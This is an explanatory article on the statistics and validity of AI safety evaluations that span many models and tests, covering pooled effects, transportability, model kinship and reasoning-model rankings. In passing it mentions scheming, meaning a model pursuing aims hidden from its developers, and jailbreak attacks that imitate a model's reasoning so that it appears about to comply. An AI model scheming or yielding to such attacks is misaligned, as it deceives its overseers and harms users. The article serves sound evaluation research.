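# Generalising from AI Safety Evaluations That Span Many Models and Tests

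## What multi-model safety evaluations are and what they are used to show

A multi-model safety evaluation runs several language models through several tests of safe behaviour under common rules. Language models are the programs that read and generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tests check, for example, whether a model helps someone write malware, refuses to answer a harmless medical question, or repeats a popular falsehood. A set of such tests, with its rules, is an evaluation suite. Many suites run each model with and without a safety intervention, which is a change meant to make the model behave more safely. The change may be further training, a standing instruction placed before the user's message (a system prompt), or a second model that criticises the first one's drafts.

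Some evaluation suites are now very large. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) put 5,255 questions to up to 192 models, for a total of about a million answers. People mainly want to use these answers to draw conclusions about models, questions and settings that nobody tested, which is much harder than collecting the answers.

### How one score comes about

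Evaluators call a single question or scenario an item. They send the item to a model under a condition, which is everything about the run except the model and the item, including the system prompt, answer format, length limit, available tools, and any scaffold (software around the model that splits up tasks or passes its output to further model calls). A scorer then turns the model's response into a number, usually 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe.

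Scoring methods vary a lot. Among the eight tests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, AdvBench uses string matching, which looks for set phrases in the response. Do-Not-Answer uses a trained classifier, and several others use a language model as judge, normally with a rubric defining a pass. On most tests made of harmful requests, a score of 1 means that the model refused, but on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, it means that the model answered. A model that refused everything would therefore get full marks on most of the harmful-request tests and zero on OR-Bench-Hard.

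The average of these ones and zeros over all the items in a test is the score for one cell, that is, one combination of model, test and condition. Some suites count failures instead. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, measured how often attacks on a model succeed, and wrote the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here the *x*ᵢ are *N* prompts designed to draw out a harmful behaviour *y*, *f*ᴛ(*x*ᵢ) is the model's response cut off after *T* tokens (word fragments), and *c* is a classifier that returns 1 if the response shows the behaviour. A lower score is better.

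A model's score also depends on the conditions of the test. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing *T* in that formula could shift the success rate by up to 30% under the string-matching scorers then in use. Earlier studies had not agreed on a value, so their results could not be compared. Prompt wording can matter even more. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reported that details of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%. The location of files can also affect scores on coding tests. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of six models, the sample sessions used in training always kept the code in a folder called /workspace. When an evaluation put the code somewhere else, the model kept looking for /workspace, and its pass rate fell by 40%.

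Common rules need not mean identical prompts, however. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It calls for scoring every model the same way in all cases, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about that model's abilities.

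A cell usually reports how often a model passed or failed the items in a test, which is not the same as a probability of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% rest mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, and recommended calling such a rate an observed frequency. If a model fails 5% of the items, the harm that follows depends on how often real users send requests of that kind and how bad the consequences are, and the cell includes neither figure. The reviewers calculate that two systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once the frequency of those requests is included. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, describes such measures as proxies: nobody carries out a biological attack to test a model, so evaluators measure something intermediate, such as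 whether the model can supply the relevant information.

### From cells to effects

In an invented example, three models, A, B and C, take two tests. The first has 400 harmful requests, and the score is the percentage the model refuses. The second has 100 questions that invite a false answer, and the score is the percentage the model answers truthfully. Each model takes both tests once without a system prompt and once with a system prompt that urges caution, which makes twelve cells.

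| Model | Test | No prompt | Cautious prompt | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful requests | 70 | 82 | +12 |
| A | Truthfulness | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| B | Harmful requests | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| B | Truthfulness | 75 | 79 | +4 |
| C | Harmful requests | 85 | 79 | −6 |
| C | Truthfulness | 72 | 66 | −6 |

Model A refused 280 of the 400 harmful requests without the prompt and 328 with it, so its score rose from 70% to 82%, an effect of +12 percentage points. The pooled effect is the average over all models and tests, (12 + 6 + 8 + 4 − 6 − 6) / 6 = +3 percentage points.

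None of the three models matches the average gain of 3 points. A and B improve by more than that on both tests, while C gets worse on both. If every score had risen by exactly 3 points, the pooled effect would be the same, but the advice to someone running model C would be the opposite. The pooled effect also depends on the weights. If every item counts equally, instead of every test, the larger test counts for more and the pooled effect becomes +4.

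Some of the spread may be luck. C's drop on the truthfulness test is a net six answers out of 100, which a second run might well reverse. Its drop on the harmful requests is 24 answers out of 400, which is harder to attribute to luck. Statisticians use "heterogeneity" only for the variation that remains after accounting for this kind of noise.

### Three designs that all get called broad

Broad evaluations are designed in quite different ways. In the simplest, evaluators compare many models without modifying them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 192 models this way, and *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) compared 22, using a November 2024 version of GPT-4o as the main judge. Such a comparison can show which models score higher and whether models that do well on one test also do well on another, but not what would happen if someone changed a model. The models differ in size, training data,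 developer and much else at once, so a high score among models with a particular safeguard may have nothing to do with the safeguard.

Evaluators can isolate the effect of a safeguard by applying the same intervention to many models and comparing each model's own results across conditions. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) did this with 13 models, and all 13 were more ready to refuse under system prompts that favoured refusing than under prompts that favoured answering. Since the model and the test items stay the same, the prompt is the natural explanation, and the consistent direction is some evidence that a fourteenth model would react likewise. The same reasoning applies to conditions that were not introduced for safety, such as scaffolds and answer formats. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines these and recommends treating the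 model, the prompt and the scaffold together as the thing under test. Such studies leave open whether the effect extends to kinds of behaviour they do not test.

Other studies try one intervention on very few models but run many tests. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist attacks and then tried a wide range of attacks on it. OpenAI and Apollo Research took a similar approach in 2025 with training against scheming, the pursuit of aims that a model hides from its developers. Such studies can show how far an intervention works across situations and whether it does damage elsewhere, but they reveal little about other models, however many tests they include. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) kept these questions separate when they graded the literature, allowing that a study may give strong evidence for an intervention's effect but weak evidence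 that the effect carries over to other models.

A team's choice of evaluation design depends heavily on how much computing and labour each design requires. Testing twenty models on twenty tests under two conditions produces 800 combinations, and at 500 items per test, the team must generate and score 400,000 responses. Adding a system prompt to another model takes almost no work, but an intervention that works by training has to be repeated for each model by someone with access to its weights. Evidence across models is therefore likely to be most plentiful for the interventions that are easiest to apply, which are not necessarily the most important ones.

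### Three claims that one result can be made to carry

"The cautious prompt improves safety" could be a summary of the invented grid, and it could mean at least three things.

It could mean that scores rose by an average of 3 points in these runs, across these three models and two tests. If the scorer judged correctly, this follows from the scores by arithmetic, and it would remain true even if no other model responded in the same way.

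It could mean that the prompt raises scores on average over some wider population of models and questions, of which the grid holds a sample. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalised accuracy, its performance across the larger universe of similar questions. The margin of error is wider for generalised accuracy because the benchmark's questions are only a selection from that universe. Some pairs of models therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The same reasoning applies to models, but three models are a very small sample, and nobody chose them at random.

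Or it could mean that the prompt will help the next model. This is usually what a developer has in mind, but a precise average does not establish it. Suppose someone tried the prompt on 100 models, and 70 rose by 6 points while 30 fell by 4. The average is again +3, and with so many models the estimate would be good to within about a point. But a team adding the prompt to one more model from the same population would still have about a three in ten chance of making it less safe. Testing more models would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not reduce that risk, which comes from real differences between models.

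### A short history, 2022 to 2026

The practice of running many models through the same tests is fairly recent. When Liang and colleagues at Stanford built HELM in 2022, they found that developers and researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios. Some prominent models had no scenarios in common. HELM raised that average to 96% by running 30 models under standard conditions on 42 scenarios, including the core 16. It was more a general evaluation than a safety suite, but it measured bias and toxic language as well as accuracy.

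HarmBench standardised the evaluation of attacks on safeguards in 2024. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine separate evaluation set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks. They instead used a single collection of 510 harmful behaviours to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack or defence was effective in every case. A study of one attack on one model could not have shown this variation.

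*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry-standard benchmark from the non-profit consortium MLCommons. The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard, keeps some of its prompts hidden, and converts the results into five grades from Poor to Excellent. Version 1.0 tested single exchanges in English. MLCommons has since published grades for French systems too, and has drafted a companion benchmark that reports how far a system's safety falls when someone attacks it, which is an effect in the sense used above rather than a score.

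The 2026 suites compare more models and also deliberately vary system prompts, scaffolds and answer formats, but they have not converged on a common protocol. Ulurmak and Kurban looked for a multidimensional safety protocol that evaluators apply consistently across the leading models and found none. Organisations still differ in the attacks they assume, the number of attempts they allow and the judges they use.

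### Who wants general conclusions

Developers want multi-model safety evaluations because they release models faster than anyone can study them. When a safeguard worked on the last model, the team has to decide early whether to build on it for the next one. Companies that put other firms' models into their own products may find no published safety results for the model they are considering, and then have to reason from results on other models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers report results on capability tests, while reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks "remains sparse".

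Governments write rules for whole classes of systems, including systems that do not exist yet, so a result about five named models is of limited use to them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that test results also hold in the real world. In the United States, NIST is building shared infrastructure for evaluation. It announced in July 2026 that it would test models on datasets that developers cannot see, with common metrics and scoring, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Earlier that year, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

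Auditors are limited mostly by budget. They can test only so many items, models and conditions, and their clients will use the product in ways that the audit did not include. Ghosh and colleagues want readers to treat AILuminate's grades only as measurements for particular hazards and uses, and they say that no evaluation can guarantee safety. The NAAIMES guidance, written for these outside evaluators, explains how to choose tests, run them and keep records. It does not cover how to interpret results, or tests of refusal and of how models tend to behave, which make up much of a safety suite.

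## State the claim and the cases it is meant to cover

The claim "This system prompt makes language models safer" is too vague for any result to contradict. If one model refuses fewer harmful requests with the prompt, a defender can reply that the claim was about other models, truthfulness or longer conversations. To make the claim testable, its author has to specify the intervention, the comparison, the outcome, the models, the tasks, the conditions and the period.

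Some of these seemingly minor details can change the answer. A cautious prompt may raise a model's score by 8 points compared with an empty prompt, but not at all compared with a vendor's standard prompt that already urges caution. The period matters because vendors can update a model without changing its name.

The target population is the set of models, tasks and conditions that the claim should cover. A rule defines it better than a label like "chat models" does. With a rule such as "chat models with downloadable weights, released in 2026", two people should agree on whether the claim covers a new model.

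### Three claims in place of one

The invented cautious prompt from the previous section, with its three models and 400 harmful requests, could support a modest claim about the past:

> In June 2026, the cautious system prompt raised the average share of these 400 requests that models A, B and C refused, compared with no system prompt. Each request was a single message in English, and the models had no tools.

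The scores settle this, provided that the scorer recognised refusals reliably: the effects were +12, +8 and −6 points, an average of +4.7. A developer choosing a safeguard would want something wider:

> The cautious prompt raises refusal of openly harmful requests by at least 3 points compared with no system prompt, on average across chat models released in 2026 with downloadable weights. The claim covers single English messages without tools.

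This needs a sample of models from the whole of that population, made by several developers, and new requests besides the original 400. Even if someone had drawn A, B and C at random, a 95% confidence interval for the average over all such models would run from about −19 to +28 points. A company with a product to run would want to go further still:

> In the six months after a company adds the cautious prompt to a customer assistant built on any of these models, fewer conversations per million will end in harmful advice than without the prompt, and the refusal rate for harmless questions will rise by less than 1 percentage point.

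Evidence for this claim has to come from working products that cover several models and companies, ideally with the prompt switched on for a random half of conversations. The claim could be false even if every model in the population refused all 400 requests.

Whoever makes a claim should also decide, before seeing any results, what would count against it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives an invented example of a law firm that will accept serious defects in fewer than 3% of the AI-drafted memos its lawyers have reviewed. If 1 memo in a sample of 200 is defective, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, which supports the claim. If 2 are defective, the upper bound is 3.11%, so the claim is unresolved even though the observed rate is only 1%. If 18 are defective, the lower bound is 5.90%, so the claim is rejected.

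Reynolds concedes that an evaluator can still narrow a failed claim until it passes. After seeing the results for model C, someone could decide that the prompt was only ever meant for "models like A and B". Writing the claim down in advance doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers see that the claim has changed.

### Rival descriptions of the same results

Reynolds uses "projectibility", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, for whether the evidence warrants a particular step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Goodman showed that the same observations always fit incompatible generalisations. In his example, an emerald is "grue" if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally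 well, but they predict different colours for any emerald first examined after that date.

The same safety test results can fit several descriptions of a model, all in ordinary words, that differ on untested cases. Suppose a model refuses all 400 harmful requests in a test. This result fits "refuses harmful requests", "refuses requests that state a harmful purpose openly", and "refuses requests worded like those in public safety tests". These descriptions lead to different predictions about a request that hides its purpose in a short story or spreads it over five messages.

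Another 4,000 requests from the same source would not help distinguish the three descriptions, since all three predict that the model will refuse them. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make the general point in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that if two explanations agree about everything observable, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. A hundred requests with disguised purposes would help more than the 4,000, because the descriptions predict different responses to them.

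Goodman argued that people rightly trust terms like "green" because past predictions using them have succeeded. Reynolds names four common sources of support for generalising beyond the data, without relying on Goodman's argument. Evaluators can sample the target cases directly, vary the features they suspect of changing the result, use background knowledge about which differences matter, or repeat the study on a new family of models, at a new site or in a later period.

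### One failed fix and a conclusion about all of them

Researchers can also overreach by generalising from one intervention to others. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how similar language models' answers are to requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers per model to each request and measured similarity with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They then tried min-p, which is designed to make output more varied by changing how a model picks each next word. It made little difference, as 81% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.7 for similarity and 61.2% scored above 0.8.

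Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, quote Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". But the min-p result fits "min-p does not work" just as well as it fits "nothing applied at inference time (when a finished model is running) works". Jiang and colleagues had not tried rewording the prompt to get more varied answers, and had not shown that any change to training would help. Min-p was also a poor representative of inference-time methods, because the failure of a method that does not increase diversity reveals nothing about methods that do. According to the reanalysis, human ratings that min-p's inventors collected themselves show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling methods.

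Schaeffer and colleagues then tested five rewordings of the prompt, chosen in advance, on 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the participation ratio of the pooled answers, roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary, from 13.8 to 44.8.

The claim that no inference-time fix works covers every such fix, so a single success can refute it. The refutation holds only for what the rewordings demonstrably changed. When a language model sorted the answers by their central idea, the most common idea's share of the sortable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance, and more answers became impossible to sort. The reanalysis leaves open whether the reworded prompts produced answers as good as those from the original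 prompts, and it limits its claim accordingly.

A more cautious version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues also calls inference-time methods "an important part of the solution" and training another part. This claim stays much closer to the min-p result.

### From a refusal test to incidents in a product

Claims about products usually combine several studies, and the combination can be unsound even when each study is sound. In another invented example, a pharmacy chain builds a customer assistant on a model whose developer reports that it refuses 95% of harmful requests. In a separate study, the assistant's output filter blocked 90% of unsafe answers. In the company's logs, one conversation in 1,000 appears to contain a harmful request. These figures alone don't justify multiplying 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.10 to estimate 5 incidents per million conversations.

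Reynolds recommends describing both ends of such an inference under five headings before joining them. For the developer's test and the company's claim, the record might look like this:

| Field | Refusal test | Incidents in the product |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The bare model, March build | Model, system prompt, leaflet search and output filter |
| Population | 400 requests that testers wrote to be openly harmful | All customer conversations, mostly about ordinary doses |
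| Conditions | One English message, no tools | Many messages, several languages, retrieved text |
| Outcome | The model refuses or complies | Harmful advice reaches a customer |
| Period | One week in March 2026 | July to December 2026 |

The test and the claim differ in object, population, outcome and period, and each difference needs its own evidence. Running the 400 requests through the finished assistant would test the right object, but the company would still have to sample its own conversations to cover the right population. To connect the outcomes, it would have to find out how often a failure to refuse leads to harmful advice that a customer sees. To cover the period, it could freeze the model and prompt, or test again after each update.

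In this case the largest error comes from the population. Most customers ask harmless questions about doses, and the refusal test contains no such questions. Suppose the assistant states a dangerously wrong dose in one conversation in 10,000, and the filter, designed to catch malicious content, lets it through. That alone produces 100 incidents per million conversations, twenty times the total predicted by the multiplication. The prediction can be this far off even when the refusal rate, the filter's success rate and the frequency of harmful requests are all correct.

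Reynolds writes the principle as

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1)\wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2)\;\not\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{Warr}(C_2\circ C_1)$$

Here Warr(*C*) means that the evidence for an inference *C* is sufficient for its declared use, and *C*₂ ∘ *C*₁ is the inference that takes step *C*₁ and then *C*₂. Sufficient evidence for each step separately does not guarantee sufficient evidence for the two in sequence. Reynolds cites a real case from legal research, where vendors advertised tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved answers from trusted databases. A preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

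A chain can fail even when all five fields match. Suppose two models receive the same 1,000 harmful requests and the same filter checks their answers. Across both models, the filter blocks 108 of 120 unsafe answers, or 90%.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Blocked | Reach the user | Prediction from the 90% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 95 | 5 | 10 |
| Q | 20 | 13 | 7 | 2 |

Model Q refuses more often, and the average predicts that it will let through a fifth as many unsafe answers as P. In fact it lets through more, because its rare failures are subtle and the filter misses a third of them. In Reynolds's notation, with *B* for a model's test score, *D* for whether its answer is unsafe and *Z* for whether an unsafe answer reaches the user, the correct calculation is

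$$P(Z\mid B)=\sum_{d}P(Z\mid D=d,\,B)\,P(D=d\mid B)$$

The filter's success rate has to be the rate for models with that score. An overall rate is enough if the score adds no information about the filter's success once *D* is known, but here the score does add information. If the filter study had published only its overall rate of 90%, readers could not have found the problem.

Instead of using the refusal score, the pharmacy chain can sample its own conversations and count the harmful answers, which Reynolds calls replacement. This may be the best basis for the company's decision, but it would not show that refusal scores predict incidents, because one product built on one model has only one score.

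### When an effect can be carried to a new setting

The claim that a prompt reduces harm is causal, and Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers may carry a causal effect from one population to another. They call this transportability. In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If age alters the response, the Los Angeles average will be wrong for New York. But if the trial measured the effect at each age, the researchers can reweight those results by the ages of New Yorkers:

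$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here *do*(*x*) means giving the treatment, *y* is the outcome, *z* is the age group, and the star marks New York.

The same arithmetic works for a system prompt. Suppose a cautious prompt raises refusals by 2 points on direct requests and by 12 points on role-play requests. A test with equal numbers of each will show a gain of 7 points. If 90% of the harmful requests a product receives are direct and the rest use role-play, the expected gain in the product is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 points. To calculate this, the evaluator has to know that role-play changes the effect, measure the effect for both kinds of request, and count both kinds in the product's traffic. The evaluator also has to assume that the prompt works as well on role-play in the product as it did in the test.

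Adjusting for a stand-in instead of the real factor can give the wrong result. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, age affects how people respond to a treatment, but only language skill was recorded, which correlates with age and has no effect on the response itself. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skill will tend to differ in age, and so in their response. Message length might mislead safety evaluators in the same way, because long messages may be mostly role-play in a test but mostly pasted documents in a product.

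Researchers cannot tell from the data alone which correction is right, because different causes can produce the same figures but require different formulas. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore ask them to draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. If every mechanism might differ, the trial results do not carry over.

This is a serious obstacle to claims about new models. Some property of model C in the invented grid turned the prompt's effect negative. Until evaluators know what that property is and can measure it in a fourth model, they have no variable to reweight by. They can still estimate how often such reversals occur among similar models, but that is a statistical forecast and needs a good sample of models.

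Pearl and Bareinboim also observe that researchers like to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing threats looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed that regulators reverse this habit by having developers who rely on evaluations publish their assumptions, with reasons, for outside experts to review. One such assumption is that a model that fails a proxy task could not carry out the dangerous task the proxy represents. Where developers cannot justify their assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart would allow no inference beyond the specific tests. They thought developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions well, so their proposal would have excluded many safety arguments of the time.

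### Whether this adds anything to validity theory

Specialists in educational testing may find much of this familiar and see Reynolds's audit as a new name for part of test validation. The professional standards that Shepard (2016) quotes in *Evaluating test validity* already define validity as how far evidence and theory support a given reading of test scores for a proposed use. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends setting out every inference and assumption between the test responses and the final claim, then judging whether the whole argument is coherent, complete and plausible. A complete argument would include the assumption that the developer's 400 requests resemble the pharmacy's conversations.

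Reynolds accepts that Kane's theory has room for everything in the audit, but defends the audit as a practical tool. Kane holds that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step, which assumes that the steps connect. In AI evaluation, it is often unclear whether they do. A developer tests the model, another team tests the filter, the company keeps the incident records, and someone later puts the results together. None of them set out to write the complete argument that Kane describes, so nobody has checked whether the results connect. Generalisability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources, has a similar limit. It works within one study's design and cannot show whether the results of two separate studies connect.

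The reply is convincing as far as it goes, but whether the audit is valuable is now an empirical question. Filling in the five fields is mostly clerical. The hard part is thinking of the difference that will matter, such as the filter's weakness against subtle answers, and evaluators have to do that themselves. Reynolds's worked example is invented, and Reynolds says the audit still needs a trial comparing evaluators with and without it on the failures they catch and the claims they revise.

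## Choose the models and allow for their kinship

The invented test of the cautious prompt on harmful requests produced 1,200 answers without the prompt and 1,200 with it, but it covered only three models. The number of answers determines the margin of error for a claim about models A, B and C, whereas the number of models matters far more for a claim about chat models in general. Statisticians treat the models as fixed in the first case, because the claim is only about them, and as random in the second, because they are a sample from a larger population.

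### From the tested models to the untested ones

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described what happens when language researchers confuse the two, a mistake that became known as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his thought experiment. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds that they spell the nouns better. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results can be statistically significant, because both are true of the chosen words. Testing more people would make each result more certain for those words, but wouldn't show whether it holds for others.

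Ball and colleagues showed how easily the same thing happens with language models. They gave GPT-4 lists of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach", and asked how often "mango" appeared. It was right in 48.2% of 500 trials. With "airedale" and "aspidistra" as the two words, it was right in 29.6%. When the prompt gave the mango-and-peach list before the question, accuracy rose to 76.2%. The usual margin of error for the first figure is about 4 points either way, but that reflects only the random choice of lists, so it is a lower bound on the uncertainty about how well GPT-4 counts.

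In a multi-model evaluation, the models take the place of the words and the test items take the place of the people. If *k* models each answer *n* items, the squared standard error of the average effect over the whole population of models is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{kn}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between models, and σ² is the variance from single items. Adding items shrinks only the second term.

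The cautious prompt's average gain is 4.7 points, with a 95% interval of −19 to +28 if A, B and C are treated as a random sample of models. If they are the only models of interest, and each run counts as a separate sample of requests, the interval is about +1.5 to +7.8. With 40,000 requests per model instead of 400 and the same average effects, the second interval would shrink to 0.3 points either side of the average, but the first would still run from −18 to +27.

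Treating the models as fixed is often right, for example when a company is choosing between four approved models and has no others to generalise to. One model is also enough to support what Milička (2024) calls an existential claim, such as "there is a model that resists this attack". In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, Milička doubts that experiments can establish general claims about models, partly because models are not independent of one another, and prefers to base such claims on how models work. That seems too strict for safety interventions. Nobody can work out from first principles how a system prompt will change refusals, and a developer can use an estimate of how often the prompt helps without proof that it always does.

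Treating the models as random is still an assumption, because nobody draws them from a list of all models, and the ones a developer cares about may not exist yet. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) suggests using about 20 models for a stable estimate of how much models vary, and would treat results from fewer than five as describing only those models. These thresholds come from research on groups of people, and Lin warns that no single cut-off suits every study.

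### Why models resemble one another

Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were among the 71 models on one public leaderboard. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found no public statement of any link between the two.

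Most kinship is easier to trace. Developers often start from another model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and train them further. They also use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Even companies that share neither weights nor outputs collect much of the same text from the web and use similar methods to teach models to refuse. *PhyloLM* (2024) uses a method from genetics to build a family tree of language models. It treats a piece of text as a gene and the model's next word as the gene's variant, and it largely recovers the known families from outputs alone.

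A model family is a group of models that share a developer and much of their training data, architecture or weights. Family membership explains only part of the resemblance between models. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to agreement on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

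Later measurements support this. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models from five families on whether claims were true, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them with one method of reading, and at 0.42 and 0.35 with another. Most of the correlation therefore remained when the models came from different families.

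A high correlation isn't always a sign of kinship. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, and suggests shared web data and similar training among the causes. But it measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes were the same for all three models. When an unlikely event happens, sensible forecasters are all wrong in the same direction, even if they have no sources in common.

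### How many independent models a suite contains

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters. If a suite has families of *m* models, and the effects within a family correlate at ρ, the design effect is

$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of models by *D* gives the number of independent models that would carry the same information about the average. With 30 models in 10 families of three and ρ = 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, so the 30 models carry as much information as 12.5 independent ones. A standard error calculated as if all 30 were independent is too small by a factor of about 1.5.

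| Models | Families | Correlation within families | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.3 | 18.8 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 15 | 15 | – | 15 |

Doubling the suite by adding three models to every family helps less than adding one unrelated model. A suite of 15 unrelated models is better than a suite of 60 models from 10 families.

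*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models, from seven families, that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on the other two.

However, an evaluator can't take ρ from a study like Kohli's, which measured whether models err on the same items. The ρ in the table concerns whether an intervention changes models' scores by similar amounts. Two models could miss the same questions, yet a cautious prompt could raise one's score and lower the other's. Estimating the right ρ requires applying the intervention to at least two models from each of several families. If the budget doesn't allow this, the evaluator can report the result for a low and a high value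 of ρ, as in the first two rows.

Resemblance between families is a separate problem. If every current model learned from much the same web pages, their shared reactions belong in the average as long as the claim covers only models trained that way. But all 30 might amount to little more than one example as evidence about a future model with very different training.

Linguists have long faced the same difficulty, because related languages are not independent evidence about language in general. They often allow for this by giving each language family its own average. *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that this method ignores the branches within a family and assumes that the languages in every family are equally closely related. Linguists therefore increasingly use full family trees. A tree fits language models less well, because a model's weights can come from one company and its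 training examples from another.

### Do reasoning models score safer because they reason?

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest recent comparisons, tested 32 open models from 13 families by its own count. It used five datasets, with about 22,000 prompts in total, and 56 jailbreak techniques, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. It also used four attacks that supply text imitating the start of the model's own reasoning, in which the model seems about to comply. The study took 4.6 million calls to models.

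The three safest models were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. All three can reason at length before answering. Li and colleagues conclude that the ranking "substantiates the significant advantage" of built-in reasoning and self-reflection.

The ranking cannot support that conclusion, because the three models have much else in common. OpenAI made two of them. All three came out in August or September 2025 and use a mixture-of-experts architecture, which activates only part of the network for each word. Li and colleagues decline to attribute the models' safety to this architecture, because developers' safety data and training methods are not comparable. The same objection applies to reasoning. Reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also appear near the bottom of the ranking, while Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning mode, is among the five safest.

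The suite is also less varied than its count of 13 families suggests, because Li and colleagues count successive releases from one developer separately. Eighteen of the 32 models use weights from Alibaba's Qwen series. The models form only eight families when grouped by the company whose weights they start from. If ρ were 0.7 within each of these families, a plain average over the 32 models would be only as informative as an average over about four independent models. Averaging within each family first, and then across families, would raise this to about nine. The true figures may be higher, since Qwen models from different generations may react quite differently.

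Better evidence comes from the models that have a switch for reasoning, because each serves as its own comparison. Li and colleagues report these rates of unsafe responses on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests, without the added reasoning attacks:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, final answer only | Reasoning on, reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
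| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

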